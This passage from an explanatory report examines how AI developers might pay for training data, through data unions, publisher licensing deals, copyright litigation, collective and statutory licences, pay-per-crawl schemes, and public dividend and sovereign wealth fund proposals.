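Change could also come without Congress. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) reported that the two federal antitrust agencies asked in February 2026 for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. These would replace guidelines from 2000 that the Biden administration withdrew. The think tank ICLE asked the agencies to protect collaborations on AI training data and to restore a general safe harbour for groups with up to 20% of a market. These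 measures would help rivals who want to pool data more than they would help a union, because a group with a fifth of the market would have little leverage in a strike and the 2000 safe harbour never covered plain price-fixing.

The states offer another route, because federal antitrust law doesn't apply to arrangements that a state itself sets up and supervises. That doctrine comes from a 1943 Supreme Court case about California's raisin growers. Nothing had changed at the federal level by late November 2026. The options Giella lists for the Congress that meets in January include collective rights bodies, compulsory licences and leaving the matter to the courts.

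### What unions and cooperatives have paid

Swash began in 2019 as a browser add-on that collects people's browsing data and pays them in its own token. CryptoSlate's *About Swash* calls it the first data union and now the largest. Marketing Brew's *These groups want to collect your data in exchange for crypto* (2022) reported that members had received an average of "a few Swash per month" when a token was worth just over two cents. Someone who received four a month would have earned about a dollar a year. By April 2026 the token had fallen 93%, to $0.0016.

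Swash still operates, with about 60,000 users on Chrome, according to Extension Auditor's *Swash*, and 649 on Firefox, according to Mozilla. But it now calls itself an "earning portal" and is closer to a supermarket loyalty scheme than to a union. People collect points for seeing advertisements and completing tasks, and exchange them for cash or gift cards.

Ride-hail and delivery drivers used Driver's Seat Cooperative's app to record their hours, miles and pay from companies such as Uber and DoorDash, and the cooperative offered to sell the pooled data to local and state governments for planning, as DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat* describes. Drivers who became members were eligible for a share of the profits, and the app also helped drivers directly by showing them which company was paying best in their area. The Platform Co-op Directory now lists the cooperative as having ten members,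 describes it as in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and names finding funding as its challenge.

Newer groups focus on conversations with chatbots. In *Data unions*, an article for the British research foundation Nesta, Curzon Price welcomes the First International Data Union, which formed in 2025 to give members control over what they tell ChatGPT. The article gives no membership or payout figures. The ChatGPT Data Collective asks people to upload their exported chat histories, which include their feedback on the model's answers. Its founder, Anna Kazlauskas, told Techzine that members should decide how others use and value this data. Members can revise or delete their contributions.

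Switzerland has health-data cooperatives, but the best known, MIDATA, provides little evidence about payment because its founders chose not to pay people for sharing their records with researchers. None of these organisations has shown that a union can win ordinary internet users a worthwhile income. The sums are so small that it is hard to tell whether better bargaining would have helped.

Publishers have organised on a much larger scale. The most complete example is Denmark's DPCMO, which has represented almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, since 2021. According to Oxford's Reuters Institute, DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they display. It has no agreement with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google did not dispute having trained on Danish journalism but "will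 not pay for it". OpenAI has made deals with individual publishers elsewhere in Europe, usually the largest in a country. No Danish publisher acted separately from the group, and none got a deal. DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

A larger group, the RSL Collective, opened in September 2025 and has about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit. It plans to sell AI companies one licence to all its members' content for a single price, but the licence isn't yet active. In Britain, the BBC, the Financial Times and others founded SPUR to write common technical standards and a licensing framework, but each member can still make its own deals.

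Smaller AI companies have been easier to sign. DPCMO reached an agreement with ProRata to build a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, made a deal in March 2026 with Bria, an image-generation company that promotes its use of licensed data. These companies need publishers' permission because it is part of what they sell to customers, while the leading developers have so far mostly managed without it.

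### What a strike can withhold

It is harder to strike over data that a developer already has than to strike at a factory, where production stops when the workers leave. In Denmark, the press publishers' group DPCMO alleges that OpenAI trained on its members' articles until at least the summer of 2024. Withdrawing those articles now doesn't remove them from any models already trained on them, and OpenAI can use older models to generate training data for new ones.

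But data goes out of date. A chatbot that can't read this week's news gives worse answers about it, so developers have to fetch new articles every day. Publishers can block the software that does this, and RSL lets a website state its terms in a form that software can read. A developer may ignore the terms, so the strike works only if the blocking does or courts enforce the terms. Professionals can likewise withhold future commissioned work. Vincent and colleagues recommend forming unions early around kinds of data that few companies have collected yet, such as detailed health tracking.

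RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes one small example. RadicalxChange worked with an arts organisation, two artists and several legal partners to create a framework under which a trusted intermediary looks after recordings of British choirs for AI training. The choirs made recordings that developers couldn't already have scraped, and agreed how to govern them before anyone trained on them. RadicalxChange is also building an intermediary for news organisations.

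People outside a union can weaken a strike by selling similar data. In the example of ten billion documents, a strike by a tenth of the contributors costs the developer about $46 million, barely more than the $43 million their documents are worth when valued one at a time. The union's power comes almost entirely from the last contributors to join, or from having data that nobody else can replace. A union of people who speak a rare language could have such data with a few thousand members, but a union of people who write English restaurant reviews probably couldn't.

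The problem is worse for personal data, because outsiders' records also help a company make predictions about the members. Cochrane and colleagues propose letting an association sue another if the permissions the other grants seriously undermine the rights of the first association's members. That might work between two associations, but it would do little about millions of unaffiliated users. Arbitration is better, because a panel could impose fair terms even when a company could replace the members' data.

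A small union can still be useful without the power to strike. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) notes that collective licensing can reduce "thousands or even millions of transactions to a manageable number". A developer willing to pay a few cents for a photograph won't pay a lawyer to find the photographer. If a single organisation could license a million photographs, the payment would become practical. Collective licensing wouldn't give photographers the power to raise the price, but they would receive some money instead of none, with less legal risk than a boycott.

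### Getting people to join, and watching the union

Most people have little reason to spend an hour joining a data union. One of Cochrane and colleagues' alternative thresholds for compulsory bargaining is that members together generate $1 million a year in revenue for a company. With 25,000 members, that is $40 each, and if the union won a fifth of it, each member would receive $8 a year before the union paid its staff. Curzon Price is more optimistic. He estimates that online advertising costs each British household about £1,000 a year through higher prices, and that most of this goes to the platforms. A union that won back a tenth would be worth joining, though that money comes from advertising, not AI training.

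In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its data policies, but it abolished the votes in 2012 because so few people took part. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design, since users could only accept or reject options that Facebook had written and understood much less about them than the company did. Their criticism is fair, but most users probably also didn't care enough to vote, and they might not care about a union's elections either.

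One solution, suggested by Cochrane and colleagues, is software that matches people with a suitable association based on their stated preferences. They would also allow companies to require users to join an association, as long as the company doesn't choose which one. Vincent and colleagues would build on trade unions, professional bodies and online communities that people already belong to. This seems more promising, because a nurse who already pays dues to a union doesn't need to join anything, and her union has staff who know how to negotiate.

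Some terms would also help people who never join. If an association got a company to stop selling data to brokers, Cochrane and colleagues would require the company to offer the same protection to all its users, and to apply the most protective terms to non-members by default. Payments would go only to members, so people would have a financial reason to join a union that wins payments but little reason beyond public spirit to join one concerned mainly with privacy.

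A union that controls the data of millions of people would be a powerful organisation. Curzon Price warns that it might be corrupted, and notes that Google and OpenAI also began with good intentions. A union's managers might accept a low price in return for a generous fee from the buyer. Cochrane and colleagues would make officers legally responsible for acting in members' interests, let members sue them, and have a regulator license unions and revoke the licence of any that misbehaved. Companies could not set up or control a union. Members could leave. They would have to prove that they were real people, since bots could otherwise inflate a union's numbers.

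The farmers' exemption has needed oversight too. American courts read it narrowly and generally require a cooperative to show that every member is a farmer or producer, according to *The Capper-Volstead Act and Defenses*, and the Justice Department has urged legislators to return such exemptions to their original purposes. Farm cooperatives can afford this oversight because each member sells whole harvests, but a data union whose members earn a few dollars a year would have to spend much of their income on audits.

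## The case for licensing deals with content owners

A data union has to recruit members before it has anything to sell, whereas a newspaper, forum or picture library already holds the rights to thousands of people's work and can sell access to all of it in one contract. These aggregators have been selling to AI developers in earnest since 2023 and have collected far more money than any data union.

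Defenders of licensing first argue that it sets a price without anyone having to work out how much an archive improved a model. The developer has some idea what the material is worth to its business, the owner has some idea what it would lose by selling, and if they agree on a sum, both expect to gain. Licensing deals can also cover material that no official would think to put on a list. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) mentions an AI company that paid for a database of dog barks.

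Contracts also let owners refuse, entirely or in part. News Corp kept HarperCollins and its news database Factiva out of its deal with OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Under an equal public dividend, a novelist who objects to a model training on her books would get the same cheque as everyone else but could not refuse.

Licensing needs no new agency, because publishers have sold their archives to databases for decades. Rob Kelly, who writes Media and the Machine, once ran a business that sold a feed of a million magazine articles to LexisNexis, Bloomberg and Dow Jones, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) argues for licensing on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, an American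 rights holders' group. The group's members would receive the money, but contracts also give developers things they can't get by scraping websites, such as tidy files, a reliable feed and fewer lawsuits.

The case for licensing assumes that content owners can refuse permission. If a developer can legally copy the articles without it, the two sides have little to negotiate over except convenience.

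### What a contract covers

Most contracts are secret, and outsiders learn about them from press releases, leaks and executives' remarks to investors. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* collects many of these disclosures.

The scope clause defines whether the developer may train models on the material, fetch it live to show users summaries, quotations and links, or do both. Training was central to the early deals with Shutterstock, Reddit and the academic publisher Wiley. The Washington Post and the Guardian didn't mention training when they announced their deals with OpenAI. The Post's announcement promised summaries and links in ChatGPT.

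Licensing terms run from two years (the Associated Press with OpenAI) to six (Shutterstock with OpenAI). Some deals have no continuing term, such as Wiley's $23 million sale of one-time access to previously published academic and professional books. A short term lets an owner ask for more if its material turns out to be valuable. Quartz reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors in July 2025 that "every variable has changed" since the company's first deals.

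Many contracts combine a fixed fee with a variable one. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, got a one-off payment from OpenAI for training and a larger annual fee for continuing use. TIME's chief operating officer said much of its revenue was variable. Other publishers prefer certainty. People Inc., which owns many American magazines, calls its deal with Meta an "all-you-can-eat" arrangement for a flat fee (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

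Suppose a publisher can choose between $10 million a year and $5 million a year plus half a cent each time a chatbot uses one of its articles. The second offer pays more only if the chatbot uses its articles more than a billion times a year. It also requires the publisher to trust the developer's count, so some publishers ask for usage reports or for records of which questions led the chatbot to their work.

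Developers can also pay in credits for their own products. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, includes some. A headline sum that includes credits overstates what the publisher receives unless it would otherwise have bought the same service. Credits may also cost the developer much less than their face value to provide.

Attribution clauses require the chatbot to name the publisher, show its logo or link to the article. This is harder when an answer blends ten articles than when it relies on one. A link brings in money only if people click on it, so some sellers now ask for more useful features. Yelp's deal with OpenAI, for example, puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request a quote from a business such as a plumber.

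Most known deals are non-exclusive, so an owner can license the same archive to several developers. The Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its terms with OpenAI if another publisher gets better ones. Such a clause protects an early seller that had no market price to go by.

The hardest clause to write covers models that the developer has already trained. A developer can stop fetching articles the day a live-access contract ends, but it still has the models it trained after a training licence ends. A careful contract therefore has to specify whether the developer may keep selling those models, whether it may use them to produce training data for later models, and whether it must delete its copies of the archive. If the developer may use the old models without restriction, a three-year training licence is closer to a sale than to a temporary licence.

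### How large the market is

Kelly had counted 91 publicly known deals by June 2026 and 99 by September. The yearly total rose from none in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, dipped in 2025, and is projected to reach 36 in 2026. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 91, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. News publishers accounted for 48, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12.

Public deals are probably a small part of the total. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean between 4,500 and 9,100 private deals. That is one insider's guess, and it doesn't cover how much the deals are worth.

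The best-known sums are these.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported sum | Date and original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million across five years | May 2024, Wall Street Journal |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | March 2026, Wall Street Journal |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | 2025, Wall Street Journal |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | February 2024, Reuters |
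| Reddit | All data customers | $203 million over two to three years | 2024, share prospectus |
| Shutterstock | Several | $104 million in 2023, $138 million expected in 2024 | 2024, chief executive to Bloomberg |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million | Fiscal 2024 and after, Publishers Weekly |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | $10 million at first, then yearly payments to 2027 | 2024, parent company Informa |

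Informa expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024, according to Quartz. News Corp's two contracts could together bring it about $100 million a year. Kelly notes that these sums are modest next to a media company's revenue but are nearly pure profit, because the articles already exist. A publisher can therefore take the money without spending any of it on new reporting. How much reaches the writers depends on their contracts with the publisher.

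Over the past two years, developers' deals have also shifted from training towards live access and attribution. Most deals announced in 2024 included training, but by September 2026 Kelly counted it as the emphasis in only 40% to 50%. Deals for live access or attribution rose from two in 2023 to 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 for 2026. When Condé Nast signed with Meta in autumn 2026, Meta was taking its assistant Muse into new countries, and Davies notes that each one brings users who ask about local news, sport and politics. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, links Anthropic's first paid news deal, with the Associated Press, to election night that November.

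Kelly doesn't think developers have run out of things to train on. The need for fresh news explains part of the shift. Developers also have weaker legal grounds for showing people a publisher's articles than for training on them. Whatever the cause, licensing revenue is becoming a poor measure of earnings from training data, because a growing share of it pays for other uses.

### Why copyright law sets the price

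A developer deciding what to offer for a training licence will consider what it would cost to go without one. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that a court would order it to pay $100 million for copying an archive, it should be willing to pay up to about $10 million for a licence, plus the legal fees it would save and the value of a clean data feed. If a new ruling cuts the chance to one in a hundred, the $10 million falls to $1 million, even though the archive is as useful as before.

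In the United States, whether AI developers can legally train on copyrighted work without a license depends mainly on fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. In particular, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new and doesn't just replace the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as was scanning purchased print books, but that building a library from pirate websites was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, brought by thirteen authors, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta on the evidence before him. But he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market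 with competing books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings apply only to the facts before the judges.

Alsup's ruling explains the odd price in the Bartz settlement. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, or about $360 million to $72 billion for 482,000 books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book, which is about four times the minimum. AP (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, when authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

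If Anthropic had bought a copy of each book for $20, it would have spent less than $10 million and, under Alsup's ruling, could have trained on all of them. The settlement's $3,000 per book therefore isn't the going rate for training. The settlement also gave Anthropic no licence for future training, and it required the company to destroy the pirated files but not any models.

The two California judges also rejected an argument on which the market for training licences may depend. Authors said that unlicensed copying cost them the fees they could have charged developers. Both judges regarded this as circular, because authors could charge those fees only if the law required developers to get permission, which was what the court had to decide.

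A federal appeals court in Philadelphia has since taken a different view of the question. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. A contractor then wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. In the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, filed on 29 September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair use.

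Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that it didn't help Ross that it had copied only 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free court opinions, but used the headnotes because that was easier. The court also cared more about the purpose of the finished product, which was the same as Westlaw's, than about the fact that Ross's customers never saw a headnote.

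Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* as finding that the market for headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing". The headline turns this into a general rule, which goes much too far, because the court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and Ross's system did not generate text of its own. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still expects the reasoning to spread. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges made a more basic legal error, because copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

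If later courts do accept an emerging licensing market as evidence, every training licence a developer signs will make it slightly harder for other developers to claim that they can train on content without paying. That gives developers a reason to sign contracts for live access and leave training out of the announcement.

News publishers face an extra difficulty, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that publishers must show that chatbots use their prose, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. Publishers continue to sue. A November update to Tobitt's (2026) *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* reported that Canadian publishers were suing Anthropic and American newspapers were suing Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine. Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press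 became public the same week.

A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining" unless the owner has reserved the right. Publishers in the EU can therefore opt out and sell licences instead. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics, and that the mining exception didn't cover this. If other courts agree, a developer that trained its model abroad could still need a licence to offer it in Germany. The High Court in London was less helpful to owners that month. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, it held that an image model that doesn't store the pictures it trained on isn't an infringing copy of them. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain.

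### One licence for everyone

The cost of negotiating limits individual contracts to owners that have a lot to sell. Collective licences, like those that ASCAP and BMI sell for songs, are one way around this. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content that AI search uses (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Each publisher's share depends on how the AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, according to an extract published at Nieman Lab (Deck, 2026). Checking a fact against an article, for example, might earn less than some other uses. Owners choose whether to join, so they keep the right to refuse.

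A statutory licence lets any developer use the works without the owner's permission, but requires it to pay a rate that a public body sets. The United States has had one for songs since 1909. Once a songwriter has released a song, anyone can record their own version by paying a fixed royalty, now about 13 cents a copy.

India has the most developed proposal for AI licensing. In December 2025 a government committee recommended giving developers an automatic right to train on any work they can lawfully access. In return, developers would pay a share of their worldwide revenue once they started selling the product. Those that had already trained on Indian works would owe money too. A government committee would set the rate, and a single non-profit body would collect the payments and pass them to owners through their associations. Owners couldn't opt out. Nasscom, which represents India's technology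 industry, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train for free on works whose owners hadn't opted out.

A revenue share helps start-ups because a company with no sales owes nothing, whereas under individual contracts it would have to match the sums that News Corp gets from OpenAI and Meta. A revenue share would also pay small publishers, which individual contracts mostly don't.

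Collective licensing is less attractive to anyone who already has a good contract. Suppose that developers with $10 billion in revenue paid 1% of it, and the collecting body shared the $100 million equally among 50 million works. Each work would earn $2. News Corp, which may collect $100 million from two buyers on its own, would probably lose a great deal. The body could pay more for works that matter more, but it would then have to measure how much each one matters, which individual contracts avoid.

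In March 2026 the European Parliament sided with content owners in a resolution that doesn't bind the Commission. It asked for fair payment and full disclosure of the works that developers use, and encouraged voluntary collective licences. It rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. Rejecting it was right for publishers and artists who object to AI training on principle. But small owners are left to find a voluntary collective that developers are willing to pay, and India's committee wanted a compulsory licence partly because it doubted that they could.

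### Charging crawlers for each visit

Websites can also charge the software that reads them. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing this in July 2025 under the name pay per crawl. When an AI company's crawler asks for a page, the site can let it in, block it or charge it. If the site charges, Cloudflare answers with the standard web code for "payment required" (402) and states the price. The crawler can then repeat its request, accepting the price. Cloudflare delivers the page, adds up the charges, bills the crawler's owner and pays the site.

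Charging crawlers for each visit needs no lawyers, so a blogger can do it as easily as a newspaper. But the income depends on how often crawlers come. At a tenth of a cent a page, a million visits earn $1,000. A single price per visit also suits live retrieval better than training, because a crawler that fetches a page to answer questions may return every day, while one that collects training data needs the page only once.

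The charge only works if the site can recognise the crawler and keep it out. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past blocks, which Perplexity denied. Google was a bigger problem. When the scheme began, Google used the same crawler for ordinary search and for the AI answers above the search results, so a publisher that blocked the crawler would have disappeared from Google's search results. Developers can also find many pages elsewhere, in free archives such as Common Crawl or on sites that have copied them.

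### Publishers without a deal

The Media Copilot describes a squeeze on mid-sized publishers. Large publishers have lawyers who can negotiate or sue, and very small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them so that people discover them. A regional newspaper may have too many readers to be satisfied with a mention but be unable to afford a lawsuit. Individual writers and artists are even further from a deal of their own, because these contracts usually include their work only as part of what an aggregator is selling.

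Defenders reply that any market begins with the largest sellers and then spreads. Of the 91 deals Kelly lists, he puts 36 under "other" publishers, outside the few names that appear repeatedly, and he thinks owners of less famous material still have something to bargain with. Intermediaries are supposed to reach the rest. ProRata, for example, promises publishers half of the revenue from its AI search product, but as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, it hadn't yet paid any of them.

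Publishers in languages other than English do get deals if they are large. OpenAI has signed with Le Monde in France, Prisa in Spain and two media groups in Brazil. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) includes a headline about a report that Google had secretly agreed to pay €40 million to Mediahuis, a large newspaper group based in Belgium. Defenders of licensing argue that developers pay for content where they have users, so they will need news in more languages as assistants like Muse spread to more countries.

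That may be true of languages but not of publishers. The first newspaper in a small country to license its work gives the chatbot its first account of last night's election. The second adds another account of the same election, so it would have to be very good or very cheap to be worth a contract.

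## The case for an equal public dividend

Licensing leaves out most contributors, because people can license only what they own and a developer wants to buy. Someone who has spent twenty years reviewing products, asking questions on forums and sharing photographs has contributed to AI models but has nothing to license. Supporters of an equal public dividend would pay that person the same as a novelist, or as a neighbour who has never been online. They argue that the whole population produced the material together and that nobody can work out how much of the value each person supplied, so a government should collect money from the companies and divide it equally.

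Diminishing returns strengthen this argument. In the earlier example of ten billion documents, paying contributors for what each document added to the rest left more than 95% of the value with the developer. No single contributor can claim that remainder, because the model would have been almost as good without her. The developer currently keeps it, and an equal dividend would share some of it with the public.

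### A tenth of a cent a word

In *The AI Dividend* (Politico, 2023; republished on Schneier on Security), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a fee on what AI systems produce. Large companies would pay $0.001 for each word their systems generated in the United States if they had trained those systems on public data, with similar fees for images and other output. Every few months, the Commerce Department would split all the money equally among the country's residents. Hobbyists and small businesses would pay nothing. In return for the fee, companies would get a compulsory licence to train on public data.

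The proposal was modelled on Alaska, which has paid its residents an equal yearly share of its oil wealth for four decades. Schneier and Raghavan gave two reasons for splitting the money equally. Tracing whose writing had shaped which answer would be difficult and invasive, since even the companies don't fully understand how their models work. And if the government paid people for the quantity of text they produced, they would write "endless drivel" or have an AI write it. An equal payment removes that incentive because people get the same amount however much they post. It also gives them no reason to write anything useful, so it can compensate people for what they have already supplied but won't bring in better data.

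Schneier and Raghavan estimated that the fee would pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. To pay $200, companies would have to generate 200,000 words a year for every resident, or about 550 a day. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the fee on about 750 words would have been $0.75, which was 375 times the $0.002 OpenAI then charged for that much text from one of its cheaper models. The reader added that software often has a model write far more than anyone reads, for example when it reasons step by step. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem, because a company that sold an answer for almost nothing would owe almost nothing on it.

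No government has adopted the AI Dividend. The 2026 proposals would take a share of the companies or their gains instead of charging them by the word.

### Half the shares of the largest AI companies

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the largest of these proposals, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. Any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would pay no cash, but each existing share would represent half as much of the company as before.

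The tax would cover AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robots and the most powerful models, so it would reach Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, which may be impossible for a firm that has built AI into most of its products. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares.

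*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, values half of these companies at about $7 trillion at June 2026 share prices. The fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

Americans might receive less than that, or not receive it in cash. Congress would have to approve the spending each year, and the bill allows it to use the money for health care, education and housing as well as direct payments. If Congress spent half the money on hospitals and paid out the rest, each person would get about $500.

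The bill would also let the fund make the payments without selling its shares. Sanders said the money would come from the dividends companies pay to shareholders, though he conceded that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to send the fund $350 billion they would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Some are a long way from paying any dividend. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Unless payouts rose enormously, the first cheques would be much smaller than $1,000.

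Sanders based the tax partly on a law review article by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* summarises their case for collecting shares instead of raising income taxes. A tax paid in shares reaches foreign investors and firms with unusual ownership structures, and the company doesn't need cash to pay it. This helps when companies are worth trillions of dollars but earn little. However, the public would have to wait for its money until the companies start paying dividends.

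Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that 69% of Americans surveyed supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Support in Congress has been much weaker. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, he will have to reintroduce it.

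### A smaller fund that the companies support

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in both AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI left open how the government would pay for it, and Tech Policy Press criticised its mechanisms as vague.

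Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already taken the idea to the Trump administration in 2025. Quartz described a plan in which AI companies would donate shares to start a fund that pays its returns directly to citizens. President Trump said in June 2026 that the public could become "a partner" in the industry. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company, though a source called the talks very preliminary. The talks had not produced a fund by 7 October, when *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) described the fund as an idea that politicians and companies were circulating.

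A small stake in a large company can be worth billions of dollars and still pay each person little. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $9. Stakes in ten such companies would bring the payment to about $90, if the fund could raise the cash without selling shares.

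*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want to offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government with a $60 billion stake in a company has a reason not to let it fail.

### California's idea and the tax on common data

The oldest of the American proposals, California Governor Newsom's 2019 data dividend, never became law, but it prompted research. In a 2021 report, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues compared ways to raise and distribute the money, and suggested starting with a tax on how much companies depend on data. Since nobody could measure that directly, they proposed counting a company's users, reasoning that a firm with many users gains a lot from their data. The money would fund public goods, and the state would not try to calculate what it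 owed each person.

In June 2026, after Sanders had announced his plan, Vincent published an updated version that he calls a "presumptive commons-rent tax". Economic rent is income beyond what a business needs to make its activity worthwhile. The commons here means material that many people produced and no company controls, such as Wikipedia, public web pages, open-source code and traces of behaviour. Vincent would have tax authorities presume that a large share of the rents from a powerful, profitable AI system comes from the commons, unless the company proves otherwise.

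In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents, and the law presumes that half of this, $5 billion, came from common data. If the company then shows that half of the data that mattered for the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly fair sources, its taxable base falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent doesn't give a tax rate. At a hypothetical 20%, the company would owe $500 million instead of $1 billion.

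To earn the reduction, a company would have to list its datasets, show how it acquired each one, and report how heavily it used each in training. It would also have to run experiments, such as training versions of a model on different mixtures of data, to show that the licensed material had produced the abilities. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and a public tax authority would set the rules. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the models and data used to generate it, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by having an old model rewrite Wikipedia.

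The tax would push developers towards licensing. At the same 20% rate, a company that could halve its tax by licensing more data would be willing to pay up to $500 million a year for the licences. Vincent considers this a success and hopes data creators will have enough collective leverage to be paid. But if developers bought the licences from the aggregators that sell them now, a forum could collect money that would otherwise go to the public, and its users might receive none of it.

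Vincent published this early proposal as a blog post, asked for comments, and listed problems he hadn't solved. The 50% share is a placeholder. A model may also be more capable because its developer used more computing power or found a better training method, and under the presumption, the company would pay for that improvement as if it came from data. The auditors would have great influence over the industry's taxes, and Vincent thinks the scheme would fail if the companies captured the auditors.

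### What the taxes would do to investment

Economists worry more about which decisions a tax changes than about taking money from AI companies. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *The future of tax policy* (2026), advise governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. A word fee would apply equally to a student asking for help with an essay and a laboratory using a model to search for drugs, and the charge would lead the laboratory to do less research.

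A one-time tax on existing shares does less damage in theory, because the companies have already made the investments, but investors would have to believe that it wouldn't happen again. The Sanders bill would make that hard to believe, because whenever a company issued new shares, including to its employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company that sold a million shares to build a data centre would have to issue two million, diluting its owners about twice as much as it would now. Start-ups approaching $200 million in AI revenue would also expect to be taxed.

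Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. Sanders anticipated this, and the bill would treat many companies that moved their headquarters as if they had stayed, but it doesn't address companies founded in other countries.

Vincent's tax falls on rents, so in principle a company would still find it worthwhile to build the system. In practice, it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. If the tax authority ignored failed investments, it would discourage people from taking such risks.

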